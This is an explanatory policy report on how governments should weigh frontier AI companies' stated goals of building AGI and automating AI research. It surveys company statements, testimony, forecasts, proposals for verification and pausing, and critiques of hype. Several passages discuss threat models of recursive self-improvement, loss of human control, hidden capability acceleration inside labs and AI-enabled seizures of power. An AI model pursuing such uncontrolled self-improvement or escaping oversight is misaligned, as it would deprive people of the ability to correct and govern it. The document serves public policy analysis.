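# Should policy take AI companies' stated ambitions seriously? The arguments for and against dismissing them

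## What the leading AI companies say they are trying to build

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They sell or give away chatbots, coding tools and access to their models. They also say they aim to build AI that outperforms people at most or all intellectual work, and some of them expect to get there partly by handing their research over to AI.

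Governments have to decide how to respond to AI companies' stated ambitions, meaning goals that a company has set out in a charter, plan, filing, essay or speech, as distinct from products it has shipped. Some people argue that a government that dismisses these statements loses time it needs to prepare. Others answer that the statements are marketing or speculation and should not influence law or public spending. The companies' wording is worth reading closely because it is often narrower and more hedged than the headlines about it.

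### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly means AI that matches or beats humans across most intellectual work, though the companies' definitions differ from this and from one another. Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, but the US administration also uses "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI of every kind.

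Automated AI research means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, divides that work into engineering and research. Engineering covers writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training runs. Research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. Favaro and Clark write that Claude, Anthropic's model, could already match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still lagged well behind them in choosing goals.

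If AI took over the choosing as well, the result would be recursive self-improvement (RSI), a loop in which each generation of AI builds a more capable next one. Getting most of the way there is quite different from getting all the way, for a reason that Favaro and Clark take from computing and that goes by the name of Amdahl's law. If AI takes over a share *p* of the work and does that share *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

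1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If AI does 90% of the work ten times faster, the whole process runs about 5.3 times faster. Even if the automated part took no time, the process would run only ten times faster, because people would still do the last tenth at their old pace. Favaro and Clark report an early case of this at Anthropic, where AI now writes code faster than people can review it. Once AI does all the work, that limit disappears and the supply of computing power becomes the main one.

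### The companies' own words

OpenAI set out its aim in a charter in April 2018. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and said it would "attempt to directly build" it, though it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. It gave no date and called the timeline uncertain. The Next Web reported that year, in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), that OpenAI wanted to make machines smarter than people. OpenAI later used a second definition in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The two definitions differ because economically valuable work includes jobs such as nursing and plumbing, which even a very clever system could not do without a body.

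On a livestream in October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the term AGI "hugely overloaded" and instead set a goal of building "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* also reports a goal of building an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, presented the roadmap, and the 2028 system was meant to be fully autonomous and able to run its own research projects, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*.

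In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had reached the first target, a claim that belongs with the record of its other forecasts. It defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *Research acceleration* describes the second target more modestly than The Decoder's report did, as an automated researcher "that can work under human supervision". OpenAI was more cautious still about full recursive self-improvement (RSI). It said that it did not yet know how to get there safely, and that its reasons for automating research did not mean it should pursue rapid RSI.

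The older language is still in use. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote in April that OpenAI's goal was to "put truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible", and warned of a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence. In *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the German technology site heise online noted that the new text dealt more with the present and with power than the 2018 charter had.

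Anthropic's wording has a different character. Favaro and Clark describe a trend at their company and ask where it leads. They write that recursive self-improvement is "not inevitable" but could arrive "sooner than most institutions are prepared for", and their timeline dates the stage at which AI trains its own successors "20XX?". They sketch three futures:

- Progress stalls, and today's abilities spread through the economy. They think this unlikely.
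- AI does most of the development work while people go on setting directions and judging results. They think the evidence points here.
- AI systems build their own successors, and people move to oversight and checking.

They add that Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This appears to be a forecast with a warning, and it doesn't commit the company to a target. Anthropic co-founder Clark was blunter in *Automating AI Research*, published in his personal newsletter that May. He put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, and wrote that the industry "is literally saying that AI R&D is its goal". His evidence for Anthropic was that it publishes work on automating alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what their makers intend. This is weaker evidence than OpenAI's dated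 plan.

Google DeepMind's public wording is the least specific of the three. It says on its website that it began in 2010 with the aim of building general AI systems, and that AI, "and ultimately" AGI, could drive one of history's greatest transformations. Its leaders are more specific when writing under their own names. In September 2026 three of them opened the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays, with the words "As we near AGI". *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they define AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain and expect the remaining gaps to close soon. The institute tells readers not to take its essays as Google's official view. A month later Demis Hassabis, the lab's co-founder, gave 2028 or 2029 as a possible date for AGI, according to the French news site 24matins (*Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée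 de l'AGI dès 2028*, 2026).

*Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), by a former OpenAI board member, lists Meta as one of seven companies with the explicit goal of building AGI. The others are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI.

The release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 showed how much the definition of AGI matters. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", a remark that Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), Shane Legg, Google DeepMind's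 chief AGI scientist, doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's own definition, and kept to an earlier forecast of a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. A government that plans around "AGI by 2028" therefore needs to specify which definition of AGI it is using.

### Four claims inside one ambition

A stated ambition usually contains four claims: that the company intends to do something, that it can be done, that it will be done by a given date, and that it will have certain effects. Some of these can be true while others are false. OpenAI's research plan is the most convenient example because the company has committed itself, to some degree, to all four.

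| Claim | What OpenAI has said | What a doubter might reply |
|---|---|---|
| We intend this | It aims to build an automated AI researcher | The goal serves to impress investors and recruits |
| It can be done | It has its "intern" and is making strong progress on the rest | Doing set tasks is one skill and choosing good problems is another |
| It will be done by then | March 2028 | The last part of the work will take much longer than the first |
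| It will have these effects | Cheaper AI, and help with making AI safe | Shortages of computing power will swallow most of the gain |

Accepting one row does not commit anyone to accepting the next, as the objections of Ege Erdil, who co-founded a startup that wants to automate software engineering, show. In a 2025 interview for Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Erdil rejected the near date, saying that models were very far from doing even fairly simple software tasks on their own. That judgment was soon out of date. By May 2026, Favaro and Clark report, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. But Erdil also had a separate objection to the fourth claim, which his mistake about coding does not refute. Automating the research effort would be useful, he said, but "by itself, it's not going to drive this enormous capabilities progress", because experiments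 also need chips and energy.

In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, takes the labs at their word about their intentions and treats substantial automation as a near-term prospect, but he leaves its effects open. He starts from a figure he attributes to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a lab with human researchers improves the efficiency of its methods by about 400% a year. If gains rose in proportion to the number of researchers, ten times as many, including automated ones, would bring 4,000%. If automation only doubled the rate, the figure would be 800%, and if people had already been finding most of the practical gains, it might be 480%. Ball thinks the 4,000% figure is unlikely, but he wants targeted policy action whatever the outcome.

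This report also distinguishes between denying, dismissing and discounting. To deny is to hold that one of the four claims is false. To dismiss is to give the whole ambition no weight in policy, and to discount is to give it some weight, but less than its author asks for. An economist in a finance ministry who thinks March 2028 is far too early denies the third claim. If she then leaves automated research out of the ministry's plans, she dismisses the ambition. If she tentatively plans for it in the early 2030s and asks for a small team to watch progress, she discounts it. Officials can also dismiss an ambition without denying any of the claims, either because they think OpenAI's plan is not their responsibility or because they haven't read it.

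An example with invented numbers shows why it matters which part of the claim one doubts. Suppose the economist is 95% sure that OpenAI means what it says. If it does, she puts the chance that the promised system is possible at 80%, the chance that a possible system arrives on time at 40%, and the chance that it has the promised effects, whether on time or late, at 50%. The chance of all four is about 15%, or 38% without the deadline. A policy that is worthless unless it is ready by March 2028 should be based on the 15% figure, while one that would still be useful in 2035 should be based on something nearer 38%. This calculation ignores other labs, which might build the system even if OpenAI were insincere, so doubts about one company's motives should lower the total less than the multiplication suggests.

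How much to discount a company's claims also depends on what it is asking for. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI warned that the overall pace of progress would probably lag behind its own measures of coding and experiments, and it asked for a rule requiring companies to report publicly on their progress towards recursive self-improvement (RSI). It did not ask readers to believe that full RSI was coming by 2028. Someone can doubt that date and still support the rule, which is most of what OpenAI asked for in that document.

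### The Senate hearing of September 2024

On 17 September 2024, Toner testified at a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on "Insiders' Perspectives" on AI. She had sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 until November 2023 and worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group. She said the biggest disconnect she saw between insiders and the public concerned AGI. People in policy circles often treated it as "a science-fiction pipe dream or a marketing ploy", she testified, while the companies' scientists and engineers considered it "an entirely serious goal". Many of them thought it achievable within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three.

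William Saunders, who had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, supported part of this, although he did not say, as Toner did, that outsiders disbelieved the companies. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) told the senators that companies were raising billions of dollars to build AGI, and he quoted the definition in OpenAI's charter. He thought it plausible that someone could build such a system in as little as three years. One reason was that OpenAI's newest system had just gone from failing to qualify to gold-medal standard in an international computer science competition he had spent years training for in high school.

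Both witnesses had left OpenAI and criticised it, and Saunders said he had resigned because he had lost faith in its decisions about AGI. They are therefore unlikely to have been trying to promote the company. Their testimony is good evidence that people inside the labs believed in the goal, but much weaker evidence of when it might be reached, since insiders can share a mistake. Toner herself told the senators that experts "disagree wildly" about what to expect and that there was no neutral way to settle the question.

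She did not think policy had to wait for one. She also thought it could do without a perfect definition of AGI, because the money and talent going into the attempt were real whatever anyone called the result. She told the subcommittee that she did not know how long there was to prepare, and asked for measures that she said would also help with the AI of 2024: disclosure rules for developers, public funding for the science of measuring AI, outside audits and whistleblower protection.

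## The case for planning around the companies' goals

Toner did not know how much time there was, and she took that as a reason to begin. Other people who want governments to plan around the companies' goals reason in much the same way. In steps, the argument is:

1. Well-funded companies are openly trying to build AI that outperforms people at most intellectual work, and to automate AI research on the way.
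2. Nobody outside the companies can rule out that they will succeed, perhaps within a few years.
3. The institutions that would protect the public take years to build.
4. So officials should start building them now, because time spent disputing whether the companies mean it is time lost to preparation.

The case depends mostly on the claim that institutions are slow. If a government could set up a competent inspectorate in a month, it could ignore the companies until they were close to success without losing anything. The claim that nobody can rule out success is much weaker. Nobody can rule out a cure for ageing by 2030 either, but pensions ministries do not plan for one. Success has to be likely enough to justify the expense of preparing for it, and how likely depends on how much harm would come from preparing needlessly or from failing to prepare.

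Lead time, the time from deciding on a measure to having it working, matters only in comparison with warning time. If a measure has a lead time of *L* years and officials get a clear warning *W* years before they need it, a government that waits for the warning will be *L* − *W* years late. For example, a hypothetical inspectorate that takes four years to set up would be ready three years late if officials had one year's warning. If *W* is larger than *L*, the government can wait without being late, and the argument fails for that measure.

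The argument also depends on an unstated premise that success would change enough, or do enough harm, to need a public response. Its proponents have very different views of what those changes or harms would be, so they recommend very different policies.

### How much warning there would be

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Toner works, held a closed workshop on automated AI research for people from frontier labs, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress towards a high degree of automation, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier.

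New evidence may not settle the disagreement, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works. If AI writes most of a lab's code, one side can see the start of a self-improving loop, while the other can see a better tool, much as spreadsheets were better than paper.

Even so, Toner and colleagues found broad agreement among participants that an "intelligence explosion", a very fast form of recursive self-improvement, was possible and justified preparing now. They add that progress could accelerate greatly in secret inside a company, with few visible effects until the company's systems began to operate outside it. In that case *W* could be close to zero. However, CSET chose the participants, and people who spend a day and a half discussing automated AI research probably take it more seriously than most experts do. The workshop is better evidence that someone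 can doubt fast progress and still favour preparation than of what experts in general believe.

Dean Ball suggests in Hyperdimensional that people could also miss the warning because most already can't keep up with AI, so they may not notice if it speeds up. He compares them to a bystander who might not be able to tell a car passing at 200 miles an hour from one passing at 300. Pundits would then dismiss automated research as an empty promise just as it was taking effect.

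In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter about automated AI research. They said it was hard to predict how much automation would speed up progress, but they saw "a real risk" that development would outrun people's ability to understand or control the results (SiliconANGLE, 2026). That August, researchers at the Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington examined the letter's reasoning. They found empirical support for the claim that the companies were getting close to full automation. In one open-ended AI safety project, for example, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23%. The case that automation would be dangerous rested more on qualitative argument, but the researchers could not rule out the danger.

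Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic, so readers who doubt the company's word may discount it. IFP also cites a simple forecast by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, that AI will be able to do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. That is about four years later than OpenAI's target for an automated researcher. Even on that timeline, an institution that takes four years to build would be ready in time only if the government decided on it by 2028.

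The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, addressed sceptical European policymakers in *Beyond the AI hype* (2025), which takes up six common questions and concedes something on each.

| Sceptical question | CFG's answer in 2025 | What CFG conceded |
|---|---|---|
| Is the investment a bubble? | Large providers already had real income: Microsoft's AI revenue passed $10 billion in 2024 | Some start-ups had inflated valuations, and investors might not get the gains they expected |
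| Is AI only getting better at tests? | In a controlled study of diagnosis from case reports, AI alone was 90% accurate and unaided doctors 74% | Companies can tailor their models to a benchmark |
| Won't basic mistakes hold it back? | Businesses were using it anyway, often with people checking the output | Unreliability was still a problem where errors are costly |
| Isn't this another hype cycle? | AI can help to improve AI, and it reaches people through devices they already own | Some companies and products were overhyped |
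| Has progress hit a wall? | New training methods were producing gains as the older ones slowed | The new methods might reach limits too |
| Isn't big change decades away? | Adoption was unusually fast, and experts had brought their forecasts forward | Earlier technologies did take decades, and physical work might take longer to change |

Most of these answers show that AI was useful and improving, not that a lab can build an automated researcher by a given date. A country could benefit greatly from AI without ever seeing superintelligence. CFG is suitably modest in its conclusion, asking policymakers to take seriously the possibility of transformative effects within years rather than decades and calling for "responsible action, not reckless acceleration".

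The exercise also shows a weakness in the argument's last step, the claim that disputes like the one CFG took up leave less time for preparation. A ministry that thinks AI is a fad will not pay for an inspectorate, so persuading its officials is part of the preparation.

### What can wait and what cannot

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) responds to people who fully expect superintelligence but think only alignment needs work now. They reason that a misaligned AI will take over and nothing else will matter, while an aligned AI can solve the remaining problems itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could drive a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years, while people and institutions keep making decisions at roughly their old speed.

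They agree that some work can wait. Searching harder for new drugs by hand now would make little difference once AI could do the search far faster. They also see limited value in preparing for nanotechnology, which they expect to arrive late. But other problems may come before AI can solve them. For instance, a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or a company. The group would then also control the more capable AI that came later, so nobody else could use that AI to undo the takeover.

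Some opportunities also close early. Countries are settling norms for autonomous weapons now, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on the use of outer space by about 2027. They note that the last significant one had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Other tasks take a long time, and superintelligence might not speed them up much. Governments can need years to negotiate a treaty, and officials have to learn a subject before they can judge advice on it. Political terms also last for years, so voters may choose the people who will handle the arrival of superintelligence long before anyone knows it is coming.

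Their most unusual reason concerns bargains that are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States and China could each agree in advance to leave the other a fifth of the world's power and resources if it won the race to superintelligence. Let *u*(*x*) be the value a country puts on holding a share *x*, with *u*(0) = 0. A country that would otherwise have a one-in-five chance of getting everything prefers the guarantee if

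*u*(0.2) > 0.2 × *u*(1).

This holds whenever each extra slice is worth less than the one before. If *u* is the square root, for example, the guarantee is worth about 0.45 and the gamble 0.20. But once a country has won, it has no reason to share, because keeping the bargain would leave it with four-fifths, worth about 0.89, instead of everything, worth 1. The countries therefore have to make the bargain before anyone wins, and it has to bind the winner afterwards. Binding the winner is the harder part, since it would be in a very good position to break its word.

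The case for starting early is stronger for some of their proposals than for others. They want civil servants to have access to the best AI models and start training with them, which would be worth doing even if AI progress stopped tomorrow. Their list also includes an agreement on who may send probes beyond the Solar System, which would be of very little use if progress stopped.

The lead-time claim also has a recent counterexample, which shows that a government that is worried enough can stop a model within hours. In 2026 the US government imposed export controls on frontier models with "about 90 minutes' notice", according to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply, Fortune (2026) reports.

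The government can't assemble in an afternoon a staff able to judge which models to stop and when to let them back. Ball attributed the government's reaction to a mix of real security concerns, politics and too little knowledge of frontier AI. The employees' letter of July 2026 was about this gap. Its signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", as Fortune quotes them, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, stresses that they asked for mechanisms to use later, not for a slowdown now.

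One simple way to gain time would be to agree in advance on what counts as a warning. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a trigger point, such as AI automating half the work of machine learning researchers. But only the labs have the figures to show when this happens, so outsiders would have to be able to check them.

### Checking the labs before writing rules for them

That is close to what Ball proposed in February 2026. He had been the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and he applied the preparation argument to a single goal, the automation of AI research. In Hyperdimensional he wrote that the debate should be about how this automation will happen and what it will mean, and no longer about whether it will happen. He asked his readers to grant four things:

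- AI research consists largely of tasks such as making software more efficient, designing and testing experiments, and building interfaces.
- A great deal of that work comes down to software engineering.
- AI models are reaching quite high levels of human competence.
- Lab leaders and staff are serious about automating research soon, and their researchers are telling the truth when they say AI writes much of their code.

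The last of these is whether the companies are sincere, so Ball's argument doesn't avoid that dispute. He asks readers to accept that the companies mean what they say, on the ground that events have largely settled the question already.

Ball's conclusion depends fairly little on these assumptions, because it is only that automation "of some form or another" will happen soon. On the day he published the first essay, OpenAI released a model called GPT-5.3-Codex and said that its researchers had used early versions to debug the model's own training. Partial automation had therefore already begun, but full automation was still uncertain. Ball thought that models often failed completely at coming up with interesting hypotheses. He also noted that labs share out scarce computing power through internal politics, which he expected to be much harder to automate than coding.

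Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* describes a range of outcomes from automated AI research. At the low end, noticeably better models would appear every month or two instead of every three or four months. At the high end, superintelligence would follow within a few months to a couple of years after automated research begins in earnest. The piece treats both as possible and something in between as most likely, and it presents this uncertainty as the most important fact for policymakers.

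Ball did not want safety standards yet, because he doubted that officials could write good ones and expected more advanced AI to change both what standards could achieve and what they should require. California and New York had recently passed laws that made large developers publish their safety plans, but did not assign anyone to check them. Ball compared this to requiring Walmart to publish its accounts without having them audited. He wanted independent private organisations, under federal oversight, to verify that labs do what they say. These organisations could also report to the government on what automated research meant for jobs, competition and national security. Verification might not require a new law, since insurers could make it a condition of covering a lab.

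Hyperdimensional acknowledges that the cost could keep new companies out of the market, that the work could turn into box-ticking, and that the labs could capture the verifiers, who might then join them in lobbying for rules that keep competitors out. A verifier that holds a lab only to its own promises will also pass a lab that faithfully follows a bad plan. Ball regards the labs' freedom to write their own plans as partly a strength, since nobody yet knows what the best safeguards are. That makes sense for a year or two of learning, but much less if the high-end outcome arrives in the meantime.

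Ball disclosed that he held a small stake in an AI insurance start-up and was an unpaid adviser to a verification institute. In June 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI to lead a new team called Strategic Futures. According to The Cognitive Revolution, he had concluded that he could not think clearly about the labs as new centres of political and economic power without being inside one, and he kept the right to publish his own views. He still leaned towards expecting AI to improve itself gradually rather than suddenly. The February essays predate the job and readers can judge them on their reasoning, but Ball is no longer an outsider vouching for the labs' seriousness.

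### One premise, opposite policies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares start from the same uncertainty and want the race stopped. The title of their 2025 book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is also its thesis. In an online supplement to the book, *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares, writing for both of them, notes that lab heads say AI researchers that outperform humans could arrive in one to four years. Both hope the lab heads are wrong but "do not, with all our expertise, know them to be wrong", and policymakers don't know it either.

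On 22 October 2025 a much broader group called for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that the work would be safe and controllable and the public firmly supports it. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* opens by noting that many leading companies have the "stated goal" of building superintelligence in the coming decade. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon among the first to sign. AI researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, according to the Future of Life Institute, and by July 2026 the statement had more than 71,000 signatories.

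IFP also thinks the companies may succeed, and it wants the United States to stay ahead. Its 23 recommendations include tighter controls on chip exports, enough electricity for AI, and making sure that developers can build data centres in America. A longer lead over China, it argues, would give the country more time and leverage to manage the risks. Other recommendations are closer to Ball's:

- Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing office, at least $84 million a year.
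- New laws would require incident reports and protect whistleblowers.
- Government and industry would develop technology for verifying how others use AI chips, and would build a fully verifiable data centre.

IFP does discuss slowing down, but only under set conditions. Experts would first identify which kinds of automated research were likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a lab crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into safety research, or into getting existing AI more widely used. IFP thought nothing yet justified this, but that somebody should work out how to do it.

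The premise that the companies might succeed leads to such different policies because it leaves the important questions open. Yudkowsky and Soares think that success would kill everyone, and if they are right, hardly anything short of stopping would be enough. IFP treats loss of control as one serious risk among several and counts delayed cures and slower growth as real harms of going slower. Ball puts more weight on the risk that officials will write bad rules. Someone who accepts the premise needs a plan, but still has to decide which of these views is right.

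People disagree about robust measures, meaning policies worth having whether or not the companies reach their goals. One of IFP's criteria is that a measure should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its dangers prove unlikely. The testing office easily meets this criterion, but it is debatable whether tighter export controls do, since chipmakers would lose sales either way.

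Soares is wary of building a case on more ordinary dangers. He grants some overlap, but argues that the measures that suit deepfakes or AI-assisted bioterrorism are quite different from those that would stop superintelligence. He seems at least half right. A well-funded testing office could warn a president that a dangerous system was close, but the warning would not help much unless someone had the legal power to stop the system and was prepared to use that power. However, a government that wanted to enforce a prohibition would need to know what the labs were doing, so Soares has reason to want the testing office as well.

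### Planning against a goal

Policymakers can take a company's goal seriously without believing the promises that come with it, though people who distrust the companies often object that one requires the other. A town council may oppose a quarry and doubt that it will bring the jobs its owner advertises. The council will still hire a lawyer and survey the water supply, because the owner has bought the land and ordered the machinery, which suggests that he means to dig and might succeed.

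Several people who signed the Statement on Superintelligence are in the council's position. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who thinks the companies' "superintelligence" really means AI that imitates people, hooks them on "slop" and makes a fortune from advertising. The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures, and cites the developers' own warnings of extinction as the reason for it. He can rely on those warnings without believing the developers' claims about the benefits.

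The economist Daron Acemoğlu also signed. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, calls him a "noted AI productivity skeptic" and reports his view that AI is likely to displace 10% of jobs within the next decade. His signature shows that someone can doubt the economic promises and still want the goal blocked, though we can't tell from it how likely he thinks superintelligence is.

Some of the companies' critics think that dismissal weakens their own side. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix defines AI hype as a false promise that a tool can do something, or soon will. He argues that calling things hype is "increasingly getting in the way" because it confuses what a tool can do with the social and political questions about it. For example, if a union opposes an automated scheduling system only because it makes mistakes, then once the supplier fixes those mistakes, the union has no argument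 left about who should set the hours.

Dan Kagan-Kans made a party-political version of the argument in *The left is missing out on AI*, published in Transformer in early 2026. He wrote that the left had largely refused to engage seriously with AI and was leaving the debate to the right. One of the people he quoted, Joshua Achiam, works at OpenAI and so has an interest in people taking AI more seriously. But Bracy, writing as a progressive in *The Critics are Right*, also thought that calling AI "fancy autocomplete" could make the left irrelevant to a public that now largely sees AI as revolutionary. This argument is about political influence, so it depends on voters expecting AI to matter a great deal, whether or not superintelligence ever arrives.

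The objection is partly right, because some measures that count as preparation are also things the companies want, such as more electricity and easier permission to build data centres. A government that opposed the companies' goal could leave those out and keep the incident reports, the whistleblower protection and the testing office.

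## The case that the goals are marketing

Inspectorates, testing offices and whistleblower laws take money and legislators' time, and a government would waste some of both if the companies' goals were only a sales pitch. Many people think that they are. They call the goals hype, meaning exaggerated claims that serve to attract money, customers, staff or political favour. The charge usually mixes five arguments:

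- **Interest:** the companies profit when people believe them.
- **Vagueness:** AGI has no agreed meaning, so nobody can test the promise.
- **Displacement:** talk of future machines draws attention away from present harms and from the companies' power.
- **Self-fulfilment:** belief in the goal brings the companies money and permission that they would not otherwise get.
- **Danger as advertisement:** a warning that a product is dangerous also tells buyers that it is powerful.

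All five arguments could be true of a company that was about to succeed. A drug company, for example, has an interest in talking up a cure whether or not it works. So each argument needs a further step to get from "this is marketing" to "policy should ignore it".

### Who profits from belief

On 21 January 2025 Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, appeared with President Trump to announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure. Son said that AGI was coming "very, very soon". The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender, who also wrote the book *The AI Con*, open their June 2025 essay *The Myth of AGI* with this remark. They describe AGI as a vague term that lets "tech moguls make off with billions in capital investment" and, to their greater alarm, with public money.

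The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, explained the commercial logic in a mid-2025 chapter on "AGI mythology". Companies improve their models largely by adding data and computing power, which requires heavy, continual spending. The promise that a breakthrough is close keeps investors paying. It also favours the few companies that already control the data, the computing power and the routes to market. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI raised up to $40 billion to pursue AGI, which Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, calls the largest single funding round by a private tech start-up.

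None of this settles whether the companies are right, and a small calculation shows how much it does settle. Suppose an official puts the chance that a lab is on course to build an automated researcher at 30% before she has heard from the lab. The lab then says that it is on course. Her new odds are her old odds multiplied by

P(the lab says so, if it is on course) / P(the lab says so, if it is not).

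If the lab had nothing to gain, it might say so 80% of the time when it was true and 20% of the time when it was false. The ratio of those rates is 4, which would raise her estimate to about 63%. If the lab has so much to gain that it would say so either way, the ratio is 1 and she stays at 30%. A motive to exaggerate can therefore make a statement useless as evidence, but it does not make the statement false, and on its own gives her no reason to go below 30%.

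She should lower her estimate only if the lab is more likely to make the claim when it is failing than when it is succeeding. If a failing lab would make the claim 90% of the time and a successful one 60%, her estimate would drop to about 22%. This could happen, since a company running out of money most needs a good story, but a critic who thinks it is happening needs to give evidence.

If the official disregards the lab's word, she has to rely on other evidence, and later results have weakened some of the technical evidence that critics offered in 2025. Hanna and Bender described ChatGPT as proficient at one thing, "predicting words from other words". AI Now cited scholars who hold that AI can't create, only compress or remix what people have already made, and a survey in which most of the AI researchers who answered doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. But Claude has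 since taken over most of Anthropic's coding and outperformed two human researchers on an open-ended safety project, which the critics' descriptions of how models work gave little reason to expect.

Another of AI Now's objections has held up better. It complained that Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert reasoning in many subjects, and FrontierMath, a mathematics test, measured only a narrow ability to answer closed questions, and that passing such tests would be a poor sign that AI could cure cancer or solve climate change. When Phan and colleagues introduced *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the best model scored 8% on the full set. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 74.2% for a model working with tools. This very large gain does not answer AI Now's objection, which would apply even if a model passed the test.

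### A promise without a test

If nobody agrees on what AGI is, a company can claim to have built it whenever convenient and can never clearly fail to deliver it. Hanna and Bender note that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of it. Their best evidence comes from OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, in which a lot of money once depended on the term.

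For years, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause's wording over time.

| Date | What counted as AGI | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 (charter) | Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's mission |
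| 2023 (agreement that the press reported in December 2024) | Systems able to generate the maximum profits due to the earliest investors, about $100 billion | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| October 2025 | OpenAI would declare AGI, and an independent panel of experts would have to verify it | Microsoft's exclusive rights, and how long it kept its rights to research methods |
| April 2026 | The payment terms no longer mention it | OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue until 2030 in any case |

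A system could easily meet the charter's definition but fail the profit test, or the reverse. One that did most jobs better than people might earn little if rivals sold something just as good for less. A very popular product with advertising might earn $100 billion without outperforming people at much. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* says payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and presents the new deal as more predictable for both companies. Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer has any effect.

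Critics can fairly say that when OpenAI and Microsoft needed a definition of AGI for their contract, they replaced the public one with a sum of money, and later dropped the test from the payment terms. A lawyer might reply that contracts need terms a court can apply, and that "most economically valuable work" would be very hard to litigate, while profits appear in audited accounts. The contract shows that the charter's definition is hard to use, but not that OpenAI's engineers were aiming at profit.

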